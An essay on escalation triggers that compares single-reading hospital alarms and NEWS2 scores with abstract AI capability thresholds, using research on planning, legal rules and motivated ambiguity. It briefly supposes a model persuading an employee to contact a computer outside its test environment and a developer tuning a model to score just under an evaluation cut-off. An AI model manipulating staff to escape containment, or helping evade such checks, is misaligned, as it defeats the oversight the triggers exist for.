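# Whether Observable Tripwires Are Acted On More Reliably Than Abstract Risk Thresholds

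## Three ways to write an escalation trigger

An escalation trigger is a condition, written in advance, that requires someone to take a stated action once it is met. Escalation means passing a problem to people with more authority or skill, or moving to stricter safeguards. The action can be as small as a phone call or as large as halting a product launch. Hospitals use triggers to determine when a nurse must get help for a ward patient who is getting worse. Aviation, nuclear power and banking have their own versions, and several AI companies have published policies that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous abilities in their models.

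The condition in an escalation trigger can be an observation, such as "pulse above 140", which a person can read off a monitor, or a judgment, such as "high risk", which somebody has to make. It seems plausible that people act more reliably on the observation. If they do, anyone who writes safety rules ought to know it, because a trigger protects nobody unless someone acts on it.

Unanswered triggers are not rare, either. In *The Prevalence and Management of Deteriorating Patients in an Australian Emergency Department*, Connell, Endacott and Cooper (2020) reviewed two weeks of records from a department that had made its alerts mandatory in 2012. Staff who recorded a reading beyond the limits had to tell the nurse and the doctor in charge of the shift, who then had two minutes to review the patient. The records showed no proper escalation for 52 of the 110 patients who needed that response.

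### Readings, sums and verdicts

An observation trigger, or tripwire, depends on a single concrete event or reading that a person on the spot can check. The chart that the Royal Adelaide Hospital in South Australia adopted in July 2013 consists mostly of these triggers. Flabouris, Nandal and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts*, studied how staff used it. The chart requires a call to the hospital's medical emergency team if a patient's pulse is above 140, breathing rate is above 30, or systolic blood pressure (the upper figure) is below 90. Any one of these readings is enough, so the nurse doesn't have to add up a score. An AI developer could write a similar trigger, such as a rule that the engineer on duty stops the run if a model under test contacts any computer outside the test environment.

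A computed score is a number that a fixed rule produces from several observations, with action required above a cut-off. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) sets out the standard British example, a score for adult patients known as NEWS2. Staff take six routine measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. Each gets 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, and a patient who needs extra oxygen gets 2 more. A total of 5 or 6 requires an urgent review, and 7 or more an emergency one. Two nurses with the same readings should get the same total. An AI counterpart, again invented, would require the stronger safeguards if the model answers more than 80% of a fixed list of questions correctly.

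A judged risk level is a category, such as "high", that someone must assign by weighing evidence. Hospitals use these too. The Adelaide chart lists "worried" alongside its numerical triggers, and the Royal College of Physicians tells staff that concern about a patient should always override the score.

Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, sets out a sample commitment for AI developers. It applies once an AI model can advise a malicious actor so well that the person would have "a substantial chance" of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. Karnofsky calls this a "tripwire capability", and other AI policy papers also use "tripwire" for any level of ability that calls for safeguards. But it is not a tripwire in the sense defined above, because nobody can directly observe "a substantial chance" in a model.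 The levels in OpenAI's framework as it stood in 2024, which ran from "low" to "critical", are not tripwires in that sense either.

Karnofsky acknowledges that testers can't measure such a level directly. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give determined people without relevant expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, ask them to make and release the weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Testers can set laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but these are slow and expensive. The most common tests in 2024 were far simpler, and many only checked whether a model could answer questions about chemistry or biology.

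A model that does badly on such questions is probably a poor substitute for an expert adviser, but doing well only shows that it can do something easier than what the trigger describes. The score may also understate the model's ability if better prompting would have drawn out more, or overstate it if the model had memorised similar questions. One remedy is a buffer, where the developer acts when tests suggest the capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly present. This is sensible, but it still requires someone to decide what counts as near.

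The similarity between a NEWS2 total and a "high" AI capability level is mostly superficial. Both are more abstract than a pulse reading, and both use bands with names like "medium" and "high", but the NEWS2 total is calculated by arithmetic, while the AI level is a judgement, however well informed. A hospital study that compares single readings with scores is therefore comparing two mechanical rules. It can show whether adding readings together weakens the response, but much less about what happens when people must first debate whether the trigger has fired.

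Compliance is also harder to measure when a trigger depends on judgement. An auditor can search a hospital's records for every pulse above the limit and count how often a call followed. Connell and colleagues did roughly this, with software that pulled every documented vital sign for every patient. But a judgement that nobody makes doesn't appear in the records. The Adelaide records for 206 hospital stays contain only four "worried" triggers. A call followed all four, but probably only because staff wrote "worried" down once they had decided to call. Similarly, the records of a company that never judged whether its model's risk was "high" would show no missed triggers.

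### From danger to action

For a trigger to help anyone, the dangerous case has to meet the written condition, someone has to notice that it does, and that person has to act. As a formula:

P(action given danger) = P(fires given danger) × P(noticed given fired) × P(acts given noticed)

(Strictly, the last two terms should also be conditional on danger, and the formula leaves out people who act on a hunch with no trigger at all.)

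Things go wrong at every link. Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken (2025), in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, describe earlier research in which observers on the wards saw nursing staff measure breathing rates inaccurately, record readings late or incompletely, and escalate some cases but not others. A miscounted breathing rate can keep a trigger from firing, and a late entry means that people notice the problem later. Selective escalation belongs to the last link and may be neglect or a considered choice.

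The action rate, meaning the share of fired triggers that were followed by the required action, covers only the last two links. It leaves out every dangerous case that never set off the trigger, so it can rank two triggers in the wrong order. In an invented example, 1,000 ward patients are in real danger. The single-reading trigger fires for 400 of them. Staff notice 95% of those firings and act on 90% of what they notice, so 342 patients get help. The score fires for 800 patients. Staff notice 85% of those firings and act on 70% of what they notice, so 476 get help. The single reading has a higher action rate, about 86% against 60%, but the score gets help to 134 more patients. At the same action rate, the single reading would have to fire for about 557 of the 1,000 to help as many patients as the score.

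A low action rate can be harmless, because the rate includes false alarms. When nurses ignore a trigger, the rate drops by the same amount whether the patient turns out to be fine or is in danger. The links also affect each other. Lowering the cut-off makes the trigger fire for more of the patients in danger, but also for many who are not, and busy staff may start to discount it. The group that designed the original score worried that a trigger could be so sensitive that it swamped the response teams, or so insensitive that the teams never came.

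### Two patients, two charts

Two made-up patients show how much two mechanical rules can differ. The points below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), and the tiers from the limits that Flabouris and colleagues list for the Adelaide chart. The lowest of that chart's three tiers requires a review by a senior ward nurse, and the middle one brings the admitting team's doctors and nurses. The highest brings the medical emergency team, which consists of two doctors from the acute medical unit and two intensive care nurses, with an intensive care doctor on request.

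| Patient | Reading | NEWS2 points | Adelaide tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Breathing rate 22 | 2 | Lowest |
| A | Oxygen saturation 94%, breathing air | 1 | Lowest |
| A | Systolic pressure 105 | 1 | None |
| A | Pulse 112 | 2 | Lowest |
| A | Temperature 38.2 °C | 1 | Lowest |
| A | Alert | 0 | None |
| **A** | **Overall** | **7** | **Lowest** |
| B | Pulse 145 | 3 | Highest |
| B | Everything else normal | 0 | None |
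| **B** | **Overall** | **3** | **Highest** |

None of Patient A's readings is alarming alone, but together they score 7. At that score, the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to immediately inform the medical team, at specialist registrar level or above. A team with critical care skills must make an emergency assessment, and staff must monitor the vital signs continuously and consider moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit. In Adelaide, a senior ward nurse visits the same patient.

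The gap can be wider than that. The Royal College of Physicians points out that a patient can score 12 on NEWS2 without any extreme reading, with 2 points each for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse and temperature. In Adelaide, those readings alone would place the same patient no higher than the middle tier.

Patient B, by contrast, has one very abnormal reading, and the rest are normal. In Adelaide, staff must call the emergency team for a pulse of 145. On NEWS2, that pulse scores 3 points. A total of 3 made up of smaller scores falls in the low band, where a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to do anything more. But a score of 3 on any single measurement, which the chart colours red, requires an urgent ward-based response, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017). The nurse tells the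 medical team, who review the patient and decide whether to escalate, and staff repeat the observations at least every hour. NEWS2 therefore combines a computed score with an observation trigger.

In the 2012 version, that built-in trigger, a single red score, ranked equally with a total of 5. The Royal College of Physicians lowered its rank in 2017 after an analysis of a large patient dataset. Compared with escalating on totals of 5 or more, escalating on single red scores would have added 40% to the workload and caught only 3% more of the bad outcomes.

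The College cites a comparison over almost 104,000 admissions in which the original score separated high-risk from low-risk patients well, while 44 sets of single-reading criteria tended to trigger often. The College is not a neutral judge of its own score, but the finding is consistent with the arithmetic of Patient A. The comparison tested only how well the criteria identify high-risk patients, so it leaves open whether a nurse who sees a total of 7 is as likely to call for help as one who sees a pulse of 145.

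One weakness of scores is that people add them up wrong. Connell and colleagues cite an error rate of up to 29% for systems like NEWS2. They describe single-reading criteria as easier to use, but prone to trigger up to 15% more often. For Patient A, an error of just one point would lower the score from 7 to 6 and change the response from an emergency assessment to an urgent one.

Calculating the score also requires some judgement. Patients with one type of chronic respiratory failure normally have lower oxygen levels, so a clinician can put them on a second saturation scale, where 94% on air scores 0. Patient A's total would then be 6. New confusion scores 3, and somebody has to decide whether the confusion is new or the patient's usual state. The College gives staff a rule for this judgement, which is to assume the confusion is new if they are in doubt.

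Other places combine totals, single readings and clinical judgement differently, so a comparison of "score hospitals" with "single-reading hospitals" is likely to be a comparison of mixed systems. Southern Cross Healthcare's *Adult observations and use of early warning score (EWS) policy*, from New Zealand, has a total and a single-reading rule, as NEWS2 does, but reverses their priority. If the total is 5 and one reading is in the red zone, staff take the red-zone action. Allowah's *Between The Flags Clinical Emergency Response System* (2023), which applies a New South Wales chart for children, starts from single readings in coloured zones, but three or more in the yellow zone together trigger a call to the rapid response team. Adding such a count to the Adelaide chart would have picked up Patient A's four low-tier readings. In one version of the British score, nurses can raise or lower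 the total based on their own clinical assessment.

### What else changes with the wording

Suppose an audit found that staff responded to "pulse above 140" more often than to "total of 5 or more". Concreteness could explain the difference, but so could any of several other things that usually change along with it.

Triggers differ most obviously in how often they fire. Flabouris and colleagues observed 416 patients on the Adelaide chart, of whom 43% met a lowest-tier limit within 24 hours and 4% met a highest-tier one. A nurse who sees one kind of trigger all day and the other once a week may well treat them differently, whatever their wording. Rarer triggers also tend to mark sicker patients. The Royal College of Physicians reports that among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who first scored 0–4 died within 30 days, against 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. People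 may be responding to how ill the patient looks.

A trigger may or may not name an action. At 7 points NEWS2 specifies who must come and with what skills, but at 1–4 points it leaves a nurse to decide what to do, so a precise score leads to a judgement call. Who has to act, and where, also matters. The written criteria were the same throughout the department that Connell and colleagues audited, so their wording can't explain why staff escalated care for 75% of the deteriorating patients in the resuscitation cubicles but only about 16% of those in the waiting room. These groups are small (20 and 13 patients, going by the percentages), so the exact figures deserve little weight.

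Adelaide provides a similar check. Nearly all of its triggers are single readings, and a pulse of 110 is as concrete as a pulse of 150. Yet where no doctor had altered the limits for the patient, staff failed to call for 77.5% of lowest-tier triggers and 40% of highest-tier ones. The difference between an observation and an abstraction does not explain that gap.

A clean test would change only the wording of the trigger and hold all this fixed. The same staff would look after the same sort of patients, and the two triggers would fire equally often, for equally sick patients, and require the same call to the same team.

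For AI companies, the hardest factor to hold fixed would be the burden of acting on a trigger. Flabouris and colleagues cite figures suggesting that a rapid response team typically spends 17 to 20 minutes at the bedside. Under the kind of commitment Karnofsky describes, a developer whose model crosses the line without adequate protections may have to hold the product back or stop developing it further. If companies acted on their triggers less often than nurses do, this difference in burden might be enough to explain it.

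## Theories of why a trigger's wording might change behaviour

Even if acting on a trigger were equally burdensome for everyone, a manager who has to decide whether a model's risk is "high" might act less often than a nurse who sees a pulse of 145. Psychologists, legal scholars and economists have suggested different reasons for this difference, which lead to different predictions about when it should be largest.

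### A plan needs a cue

Psychologists call a plan of the form "When situation x arises, I will perform response y" an implementation intention. Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, contrasts it with a goal intention, such as the intention to exercise regularly, which commits a person to an outcome but leaves open when, where and how to start. In Gollwitzer's theory, the plan helps in two ways. Choosing the situation beforehand keeps it accessible in memory, so people notice it even when they are busy. Linking it to a response lets them start quickly, without deliberating again. Bieleke et al. (2018), in *More than planned*, describe the same two processes. These processes correspond to noticing and acting, the last two links in the chain from danger to action.

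Gollwitzer describes experiments in which people planned to act when a specific situation arose. In one, participants repeated aloud the words they heard in one ear while other words played in the other. They did much worse when the words in the other ear described the situation in their plan. In another, participants planned to respond fast whenever the number 3 appeared on a screen, while also doing a second task. The plan sped them up about as much when the second task was hard as when it was easy, which is encouraging for the use of triggers on a busy ward.

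People can see whether the number 3 is on a screen, but judging that a risk is "high" takes the kind of effortful, on-the-spot deliberation that a plan is supposed to remove. If plans work by helping people recognise a situation, and people can't recognise a risk level without first working it out, then a plan triggered by "high risk" should help less than one triggered by a 3. It would count against this theory if staff responded to "high risk" as promptly as to a pulse reading when the patients were equally sick and the decision was the same.

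Whether a computed score works as a cue could depend on who calculates it. A total of 7 that software displays in red is as good a cue as a pulse of 145, but a total that the nurse has to add up isn't a cue until the nurse has done the sum. Automatic scoring should therefore close much of any gap in how reliably nurses act on scores and single readings.

The claim that concrete plans help more than vague ones is an inference from the finding that plans help. Gollwitzer mostly compares people who have a plan with people who have only a goal, and only experiments can show how large the benefit is and what effect a vaguer cue has. The theory also has limits. Plans made no difference to holiday projects that students already found easy. Planning when to check their breasts for lumps helped only women who strongly intended to do it. And when experimenters told participants that they no longer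 had to reach a goal, the plan's effect had disappeared 48 hours later.

This last result matters for organisations, where one person often writes the plan and another carries it out. People don't have to invent a plan themselves for it to work, since in some of Gollwitzer's experiments the experimenter supplied the wording, but they do have to want the goal. At an AI company, an engineer might see the test result, a safety team interpret it and executives decide what to do, all under a policy that a committee wrote before some of them joined. The engineer may come to report a bad result automatically, but no board stops a launch that way. If the theory is right, concrete wording should therefore influence the first report more than the final decision. If boards responded to it as strongly as engineers, something other than habit would have to explain the effect.

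### The cost of working out what a trigger means

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 90 km/h", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares the two largely by cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to decide in advance what it requires. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to interpret it when they decide how to act, and courts have to do so again when they judge those actions.

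Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. He treats how detailed a command is as a separate question. NEWS2 is far more detailed than a single limit on the pulse, but both are rules because their numbers were chosen beforehand. "High risk" is a standard even if it has been in a published policy for years. A company that chose the pass mark for a test only after seeing the results would have a precise number with the main weakness of a standard.

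How often a case recurs determines which is cheaper. Say a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, while a standard costs S to write and s each time. Over n cases, the rule is cheaper when R + nr is less than S + ns. If the rule is the cheaper one to apply, that means:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

In an invented example, a rule takes 400 hours of expert time to write and six minutes to apply, while a standard takes 20 hours to write and two hours to apply. The rule takes 380 more hours to write but saves 1.9 hours per case, so it saves time overall after 200 cases. A large hospital could reach 200 cases in days, but a developer that assesses five models a year for four dangerous capabilities would need ten years, and by then the rule might well be out of date.

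Rules may still suit AI developers better than standards, because judging a model's risk takes much longer than two hours. If each judgement took 100 hours, a rule would save more time than it took to write by the fourth case. Companies that shared a rule would reach that point sooner, because they would only have to write it once. But any rule covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. If the harm from those mistakes outweighs the interpretation time saved per case, the rule never becomes the better choice, however often the case recurs.

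Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to what they are about to do. If this is why concrete triggers work better, their advantage should be largest among people who lack the time or expertise to interpret a vague one. It should shrink when an expert is available to tell them whether the trigger has fired. If it doesn't shrink, the cause is probably something else, perhaps that people could work out the answer but would prefer not to.

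### Convenient doubt

People who don't want to act can use a vague trigger as an excuse. This assumes that acting requires some sacrifice and that they want to see themselves, and be seen by others, as decent. When a trigger has clearly fired, they must either make the sacrifice or look bad, but when it is unclear, they can decide that it hasn't fired and avoid both. Vague triggers should therefore fail most when acting requires a large sacrifice.

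*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested the underlying idea with small sums of money. In the basic choice, participants could take $6 and leave another person $1, or take $5 and leave the other person $5 (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006). Most chose the equal split, but participants were significantly less generous when they could leave the link between their choice and its result uncertain. The researchers concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, even to themselves.

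In one version, participants didn't automatically know how their choice would affect the other person, but could find out for free by clicking a button. Many chose not to, and fair behaviour fell. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title, got the same result in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, pooled 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their actions affected others, and that this reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points.

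Observation triggers are vulnerable to this too. A pulse limit has no effect if nobody takes the pulse, and a company can avoid an unwelcome test result by not running the test. A concrete trigger therefore also needs to specify who must check and how often.

In another version, two participants made the choice together, and the third party got the bad deal only if both of them chose it. Each was much more likely to choose it than when deciding alone. The payoffs were clear, so vague wording can't have been the cause, and a clearer trigger might not help a committee whose members can each hold someone else responsible. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* makes the related point that people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it.

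Uncertainty can also change what people believe. In *Self-serving interpretations of ambiguity in other-regarding behavior*, Haisley and Weber (2010) offered participants a choice between a fairly equal split and a less generous one in which the other person's payment depended on a lottery. Participants chose the unfair option more often when the lottery's odds were ambiguous than when they knew the odds were even. People usually dislike ambiguous odds, but here they were optimistic about them on someone else's behalf. In an earlier version of the work, *Favorable Interpretations of Ambiguity and Unstable Preferences for Fairness*, Haisley and Weber (2005) found that this optimism persisted even when participants could earn money by estimating accurately. It disappeared when the experimenters held participants to the attitude to ambiguity they had expressed before they had any reason to be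 biased. This is a good argument for making a company write down how it will interpret a borderline result before it has one.

Self-interest can also affect what people see. *Ambiguous situations make it easier to justify ethical transgressions*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes experiments in which participants were asked to report the number on the die nearest to a target. When their pay depended on the number they reported, their answers tended to shift towards the second-nearest die if it showed a higher number, especially when the target lay almost midway between the two. The higher number had no such effect when the experimenters paid for accuracy instead. People may make the same sort of mistake with a reading near a cut-off.

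Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, measured compliance with an explicit rule. Their 1,620 American participants each moved a circle on a screen to a traffic light and then over a finish line. The rule was to wait for green, and participants knew nobody would punish them for breaking it. They started with 20 points, worth £1 in total, and lost a point every second until they finished. For some, the light went straight from red to green after 12 seconds, while for others it turned yellow after 9 seconds and then green after 12.

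With no other participant to copy, 58% of people waited for green when there was no yellow light, and 39% waited when there was one. The whole drop came from people who moved during the last three seconds, when waiting for green would have cost them 3 more points, or 15 pence. In a follow-up study with different participants, the yellow light also weakened disapproval of people who bent the rule. Unclear rules can also make people more cautious, and Molleman and colleagues had not predicted the direction of the effect when they planned the experiment.

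The rule "wait until green" is just as exact when a yellow light comes first, so the experiment tested a grey area in the situation more than vague wording. A precise trigger may be less effective if a milder signal comes before it, such as an amber band on a chart or a test result that is "approaching" the limit. Compliance also fell, to 39%, when participants saw someone else set a bad example by moving at 9 seconds, even without a yellow light. Adding the yellow light lowered it hardly any further, so one excuse seems to be enough for people who want one.

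*Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared rules and standards more directly. The two had similar effects on compliance unless participants had information about social norms. A second study found a similar relationship between self-interest and legal ambiguity. This supports the view that vagueness does little harm until people have a reason to prefer one interpretation.

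The effect of a trigger's wording may depend on the cost of acting on it, which can range from 15 pence to a cancelled product launch, and the relationship may not be linear. If acting costs almost nothing, people don't need an excuse to avoid it, so wording should hardly matter. As the cost rises, vague triggers should start to fail before concrete ones. At very high costs, people may ignore concrete triggers too, which would narrow the gap again. In the traffic light experiment, 42% broke a perfectly clear rule to save 50 pence at most. The theory would be wrong if, as the cost rose, responses to vague and concrete triggers fell at the same rate throughout.

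In *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019) found that participants gave less when either the cost or the benefit of a donation was ambiguous. Even when a trigger is worded so that it is clear exactly when to act, people can still find excuses not to if nobody knows what the required action will cost or whether it will help.

### Who has to prove what

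A precise line doesn't settle what to do when the evidence is imprecise. One policy might require action once tests show that a model has crossed the line, while another might require action unless tests show that it hasn't. The two policies would be equivalent if measurements were perfect.

Suppose a developer must add safeguards if its model raises a novice's chance of completing a difficult laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points. The developer recruits 100 novices and gives half of them the model. Of the 50 with the model, 8 succeed, compared with 4 of the 50 without it. The estimated increase is 8 points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 21 points.

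| Policy | What it requires | Result | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act once crossing is shown | Whole interval above 10 | Lower end is −5 | Carry on |
| Act unless crossing is ruled out | Whole interval below 10, or else act | Upper end is 21 | Add safeguards |

The two policies require opposite actions, even though the threshold, the experiment and the data are the same. The second policy is also much stricter than it sounds. Even if only 4 people had succeeded in each group, the upper end of the interval would have been almost 11 points, and the developer would still have had to act. If the true success rates were 16% and 8%, the developer would need about 2,000 people in each group to bring the upper end down to 10 points.

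The choice of policy also changes the developer's incentive to gather evidence. A developer that has to act only on proof benefits from a small study or none at all, because doubt lets it carry on. If it has to act unless it can show that the model is safe, it has a reason to fund a better study, because doubt would force it to act. A self-serving developer would then look for leeway elsewhere, such as in what counts as "ruled out". The College's instruction to treat confusion as new when in doubt also makes action the default, though it leads to some unnecessary calls.

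If the burden of proof is what matters, two triggers with the same threshold but opposite defaults should be acted on at very different rates when the evidence is uncertain, and at similar rates when it is clear. Concrete wording would then matter less than it appears to, because part of its apparent advantage would come from leaving fewer uncertain cases.

### The case against concrete triggers

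The most obvious problem with a list of concrete triggers is that whoever writes it has to foresee the danger. The invented rule about a model that contacts a computer outside the test environment would miss a model that persuaded an employee to make the contact for it. Watching for the listed signs may also make staff pay less attention to everything else, just as words from people's plans drew their attention away from their assigned task in the listening experiment.

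People can also obey the letter of a trigger while defeating its purpose. If safeguards become compulsory at 80% on a fixed list of questions, a developer can train its model to score 79% without making it any less capable. A nurse who would rather not call for help can count 30 breaths a minute instead of 31. Molleman and colleagues point out that grey areas arise when a rule fails to cover some kinds of behaviour, so a very specific rule can create wiggle room just outside what it covers.

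A clear trigger can also commit people to the wrong act. Gollwitzer describes students who did tedious arithmetic while clips from award-winning commercials interrupted them. A plan to ignore each distraction generally helped, but a plan to work harder whenever one arose helped only students with low or medium motivation, possibly because it made highly motivated students try too hard. The cue was equally clear in both plans. In a hospital, the wrong act might be an emergency call for a patient whose oxygen is always low. At an AI company, it might be a shutdown that also cuts off the people who need the model to investigate what went wrong.

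The usual reply is to pair the concrete triggers with a general duty to escalate any serious concern, as NEWS2 and the Adelaide chart both do. Staff must then report serious concerns even if they aren't on the list. This addresses unforeseen dangers and partly addresses gaming, since a colleague who notices that the model has scored a suspicious 79% must report it.

A duty to raise more alarms doesn't prevent wrong acts, because people still have to act on a mistaken alarm. Preventing them requires a power to override the trigger, which again lets people judge in their own interest. That danger is smaller if the person with this power loses nothing by acting and has to record the reasons for an override.

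The general duty to speak up is itself a standard, so, like other vague triggers, it should be weakest when people have a lot to lose by speaking up. People may also take the fact that nothing on the list has been triggered as proof that all is well. Whether this makes combining the list with a general duty worse than relying on judgement alone depends mostly on how many of the dangers the list covers.

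Suppose that without a list of triggers, staff would act on 50 of 100 dangerous cases. If a list covers 60 of the cases and staff act on 90% of those, they act on 54, which is more than before even if they stop looking for anything else. If the list covers only 30, the same response rate gives 27, and staff would have to act on 23 of the other 70, about a third, to match the original 50. A hospital can estimate its list's coverage from the records of past patients, but a developer writing triggers for harms that no model has yet caused has to guess.

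## Experiments on trigger wording and randomised trials in hospitals

The obvious way to test a trigger's wording is to describe the same event to people in two ways and count how often they act when it occurs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this with a letter of the alphabet in *Effect of Encoding on Prospective Memory*. Prospective memory is remembering to do something at the right moment, such as posting a letter when passing a postbox.

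### One letter, two descriptions

Students watched letters appear one at a time on a screen and pressed one key if a letter matched the one before it and another if it didn't. They also had to press the spacebar whenever a target appeared. The instructions described the target as "the vowel U" in one block of trials and as "vowels" in the other. U was the only vowel that appeared in either block, six times among 94 ordinary trials, so students had to detect the same letter and press the same key under both descriptions. Half the students started with the specific description.

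Students who read the instructions caught 78% of the Us when they were looking for U and 64% when they were looking for vowels. Students who heard the instructions through earphones caught 87% and 75%. The average gap is 13 percentage points, but this estimate is rough because the analysis included only 56 students. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 23 points.

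Every student knew that U is a vowel, so the vaguer wording can't have left them unsure whether the target had appeared. They also had nothing to gain by ignoring it. Difficulty of interpretation and convenient doubt are therefore unlikely explanations, which leaves Gollwitzer's explanation that people spot a situation more easily if they have fixed on it beforehand.

The vaguer description also slowed the students' main task, from 670 to 759 milliseconds per letter for those who had read the instructions and from 710 to 740 for those who had heard them. They apparently put more effort into looking out for vowels but still missed more. Results varied about twice as much between students under the "vowels" instruction, which suggests that some coped well and others missed a lot. The gap might have been wider if each student had done only one of the blocks, because anyone who had already spent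 a block looking for the letter U could guess which vowel to expect.

Still, "vowels" is only slightly vague. Everybody has memorised the short list of vowels, so the term is more like "any reading in the red zone" than "high risk". Nobody has to weigh evidence to decide whether U is a vowel, and responding takes one press of the spacebar.

Rehearsal may partly make up for a vague instruction. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had some participants turn the instruction into an if-then plan and repeat it, which improved their performance when the instruction said only "vowels". A hospital that can't make a trigger more specific could at least have staff rehearse their response to it.

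Epton and Armitage, in *Does situation specificity affect the operation of an implementation intention intervention*, got a different result with exercise. They assigned 133 office workers to three groups. One made if-then plans from a sheet listing ten specific situations, another used a sheet with a single generic situation, and the third thought about situations and responses without forming plans. Two months later, the planners reported more vigorous exercise than the third group, by 0.57 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The two planning groups differed from each other by only 0.04 standard deviations.

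This is weaker evidence against specific cues than it looks. If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, so a moderate advantage for either sheet would fit the data. Missing a cue also matters less for exercise. Someone who misses a run on Tuesday can go on Wednesday, and a generic cue will recur, whereas a student who missed a U had no second chance at it. Escalating a patient's care is more like the student's task. The office workers also reported their own exercise, perhaps inaccurately.

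### How much an if-then plan helps

Most research on if-then plans compares having a plan with having only a goal, but it still gives a rough idea of how much the cue theory can explain. If a whole plan changes behaviour only a little, rewording its cue probably won't change it much, at least through memory and habit.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 independent tests and found that planning had an average effect of d = 0.65, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and found a smaller average effect of d = 0.36. The effect on behaviour, as distinct from thoughts and feelings, was 0.27, which means the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one.

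Even these figures may be too high, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that don't. Two corrections for this gave very different averages for the 642 tests that Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer collected. Trim-and-fill, which estimates how many small studies with weak results are missing and adds them back, barely changed the average, to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages over several models of how results come to be published, cut it to 0.15, still above zero, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.22. The lower figure may well be nearer the truth, since trim-and-fill checks for only one sign of missing studies.

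Narrower reviews show the same shrinkage. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) reports one estimate for plans to eat a healthy diet that fell from 0.26 to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, the average effect was 0.31, but it fell to 0.18 when the reviewers left out small studies with unusually large effects. The average rose to 0.52 when they instead left out studies at high risk of bias, so weak methods can't fully explain large effects.

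Across the 642 tests, Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans had an explicit if-then format, when people had rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated. Plans in the strict if-then format had an average effect of 0.43 across 373 comparisons. Melum and Martiny-Huenger point out, however, that a study counted as strict only if the reviewers could retrieve the content of the plans, which favoured laboratory experiments where the researchers had supplied the wording. The strict plans may have done better partly because people carried them out in quiet laboratories.

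Melum and Martiny-Huenger tried to isolate the strict format in everyday life by including only randomised trials in which people linked a cue they could perceive to a response they could carry out at once, and in which the control group was encouraged to make the same change. Twelve comparisons qualified, with 2,399 participants in total, and all concerned fruit and vegetables. People who made these plans reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than the control groups (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48).

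Their definition of a good cue excludes plans such as going for a run on Thursday at 6 p.m., because there is often nothing for a person to see or feel when the time comes. A trigger can therefore be precise and still be easy to miss. A rule to review a model's risk every six months sets an exact date, for example, but somebody has to check a calendar to know it has arrived. Cues don't have to be physical objects, though. A 2025 review by Gollwitzer and Sheeran, as Silicon Canals summarises it, lists times, places, transitions between tasks and even thoughts among the cues that can work.

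Two field experiments that used official or medical records instead of self-report show how much the benefit of a plan can vary. Nickerson and Rogers (2010) studied 287,228 registered Democrats before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary. Callers asked some of them whether they intended to vote, then when they would go, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among people assigned to no call. Many people assigned to the calls never answered, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points. Because the comparison group got no call, this estimate includes any effect of a simple reminder.

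The benefit was much larger when Sheeran and Orbell (2000) asked women at a rural English medical practice to write down when, where and how they would book a cervical screening appointment. Within three months, 92% of them had attended, compared with 69% of the control group. Only 114 women took part, nearly all already keen to attend, and half of those who received the questionnaire never returned it. Plans seem to help most when people want to act but might forget. Conscientious nurses fit that description fairly well, but a company that wants to launch a product may not.

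Chen and colleagues' 13-point gap is about half a standard deviation. That is larger than the average benefit of having any plan at all, which is a good reason to expect a smaller difference outside the laboratory.

### Reading a chart

A nurse can act on a trigger only after somebody finds it on a chart. Psychologists at the University of Queensland ran a series of experiments on this step. In Preece, Hill and colleagues (2012), *Supporting the detection of patient deterioration*, 45 doctors and nurses and 46 novices looked for abnormal readings on six hospital charts. Both groups were fastest and made the fewest errors on two versions of a chart called ADDS, whose designers had applied research on how people read displays. In a later experiment, doctors and nurses made up to 5.4 times as many errors on the worst chart as on ADDS, even though they had experience with a chart much like the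 worst one.

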